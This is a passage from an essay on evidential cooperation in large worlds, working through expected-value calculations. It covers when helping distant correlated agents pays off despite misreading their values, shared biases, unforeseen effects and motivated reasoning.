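per possible counterpart, so she needs more than 400 of them instead of more than five. If misreadings cost her 5, the return is negative.

*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* gives a reason to expect something like this. Two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor, and only rarely evolved the likeness separately. Similarly, two agents that make linked decisions probably have similar origins, which will also have shaped their values. In the post's example, Alice before lunch is obviously more likely to decide as Alice does after lunch than a superrational stranger from elsewhere in the universe is, but she is no use as a trading partner. The author warns that he stated his views more strongly than he held them.

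The lunch example shows which link is stronger, but the link to strangers may still matter when there are very many of them.

Different counterparts can also make the same mistake. A 40 per cent chance of a correct reading could mean that four in ten counterparts read the predictor correctly, or that there is a 40 per cent chance that they all do. With a thousand possible counterparts and harm of 5 from a misreading, she expects 50 more of them to help if she does, and her expected gain is 49 units in either case. But if they are all right or all wrong together, she has a 40 per cent chance of gaining 499 and a 60 per cent chance of losing 251. Adding more counterparts increases both the possible gain and the possible loss, but doesn't make a gain more likely.

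According to a comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, agents whose decisions are linked tend to have the same biases, so a predictor should work out the result separately for each state of whatever they have in common before combining the results. She can average out the independent errors that remain within each state, but not the shared errors.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The calculation also leaves out any effect the predictor hasn't imagined. Even a small one would reverse the result. With a return of 0.05 per counterpart, she would only break even if her decision led one in a hundred of them to do something unexpected that reduced her payoff by 5 units.

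The Au and Gnau players who refused offers of more than half are a human example. A list of types based on students would have included people who refuse low offers, but nobody who refuses generous ones.

Nguyen and Aldred (2024) describe another case in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds: Potential Objections*. Suppose a distant agent can pay $1 to give us $10, give us $1 at no cost to itself, or give us nothing. We might see the second option as the default, while the agent sees the third as the default. We and the agent would then measure generosity from different starting points without knowing it.

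Nguyen and Aldred accept that unknown effects could turn a good action into a bad one. They reply that this is just as true for someone who ignores distant agents, because her decisions are linked to theirs whether or not she thinks about it. This is a good answer to the claim that ignoring distant agents is safer, but it doesn't show that helping them is worth what the helper gives up. The unknown effects may still be much larger than the known ones, and nobody can say whether they would be good or bad.

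They also consider a person who decides to act as if she had no links to distant agents, because only then would she know what to do. They are uncomfortable with this because people who always assumed they were in whichever situation was easiest to understand would have to make many other strange bets.

### Conclusions that suit the reasoner

In the calculation with harmful misreadings, a predictor who would like to help distant agents can choose an accuracy of 40 per cent, and one who would rather not can choose 30 per cent. Neither figure is unreasonable, and no outcome will ever show either predictor to be wrong. A predictor can just as easily adjust its estimate of other agents' values until they resemble its own.

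Ross and colleagues found a related habit that makes such errors harder to notice. Students who refused to wear the sandwich board drew much stronger conclusions about the personalities of people who agreed to wear it than about those of people who refused. Students who agreed judged the two groups about equally. Similarly, a predictor may see an alien as simply reasonable if it chooses as she does, and as odd if it chooses differently. The different choice ought to make her doubt her forecast instead.

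She can guard against this by settling her estimates before she works out which action they favour, or by asking someone who would dislike her conclusion to make them. She can also ask herself whether she would still think the same evidence strong enough to act on if it had suggested that distant agents want her to give up something she loves. If she wouldn't, she is probably relying on the conclusion more than on the evidence.

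### When rough accuracy is enough

Nguyen and Aldred don't think people need to settle all these details now. They recommend actions that a broad range of agents would probably welcome and that take little away from a person's own values, such as being more open to several moral views. They argue that a rough idea of what others want is enough to choose such actions.

The calculation shows when this is right. If a correct reading is worth *G* and a misreading does harm *H*, the chance of a correct reading has to be above

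*H* ÷ (*G* + *H*).

With *G* at 10, this is 33 per cent if a misreading causes a loss of 5, 9 per cent if it causes a loss of 1, and zero if it only wastes the help. In the last case, even 1 per cent accuracy gives a positive return of 0.005, and a little over 200 possible counterparts are enough to make up for what the helper gives up. Rough accuracy is therefore enough when mistakes are nearly harmless, the helper gives up little, and there are many counterparts whose choices are positively linked to hers.

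Broad actions help mainly by making mistakes less harmful. Suppose that counterparts stop trying to give the predictor exactly what she wants and instead do something that most agents like. This is worth only 2 units to her, but it suits her 80 per cent of the time and costs her just 0.5 when it doesn't. The return is

0.5 × 0.1 × (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.075,

which is better than the 0.05 she expects from tailored help with harmful misreadings. It also stays positive until the chance that the action suits her falls to 20 per cent. She can expect her counterparts to act this way only if her own choice of a broad action is evidence that they make the same kind of choice. An agent with very unusual values would gain less, because the things most agents like would seldom suit it.

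The defence fails when many agents want an action that others hate. Filling empty planets with mostly happy people may look like a safe favour to someone who thinks new lives make the universe better. An agent that cares only about preventing suffering may see it as a disaster, because some of those people will suffer. To choose actions that do little harm when she is wrong, a predictor has to know what distant agents would object to as well as what they would like.
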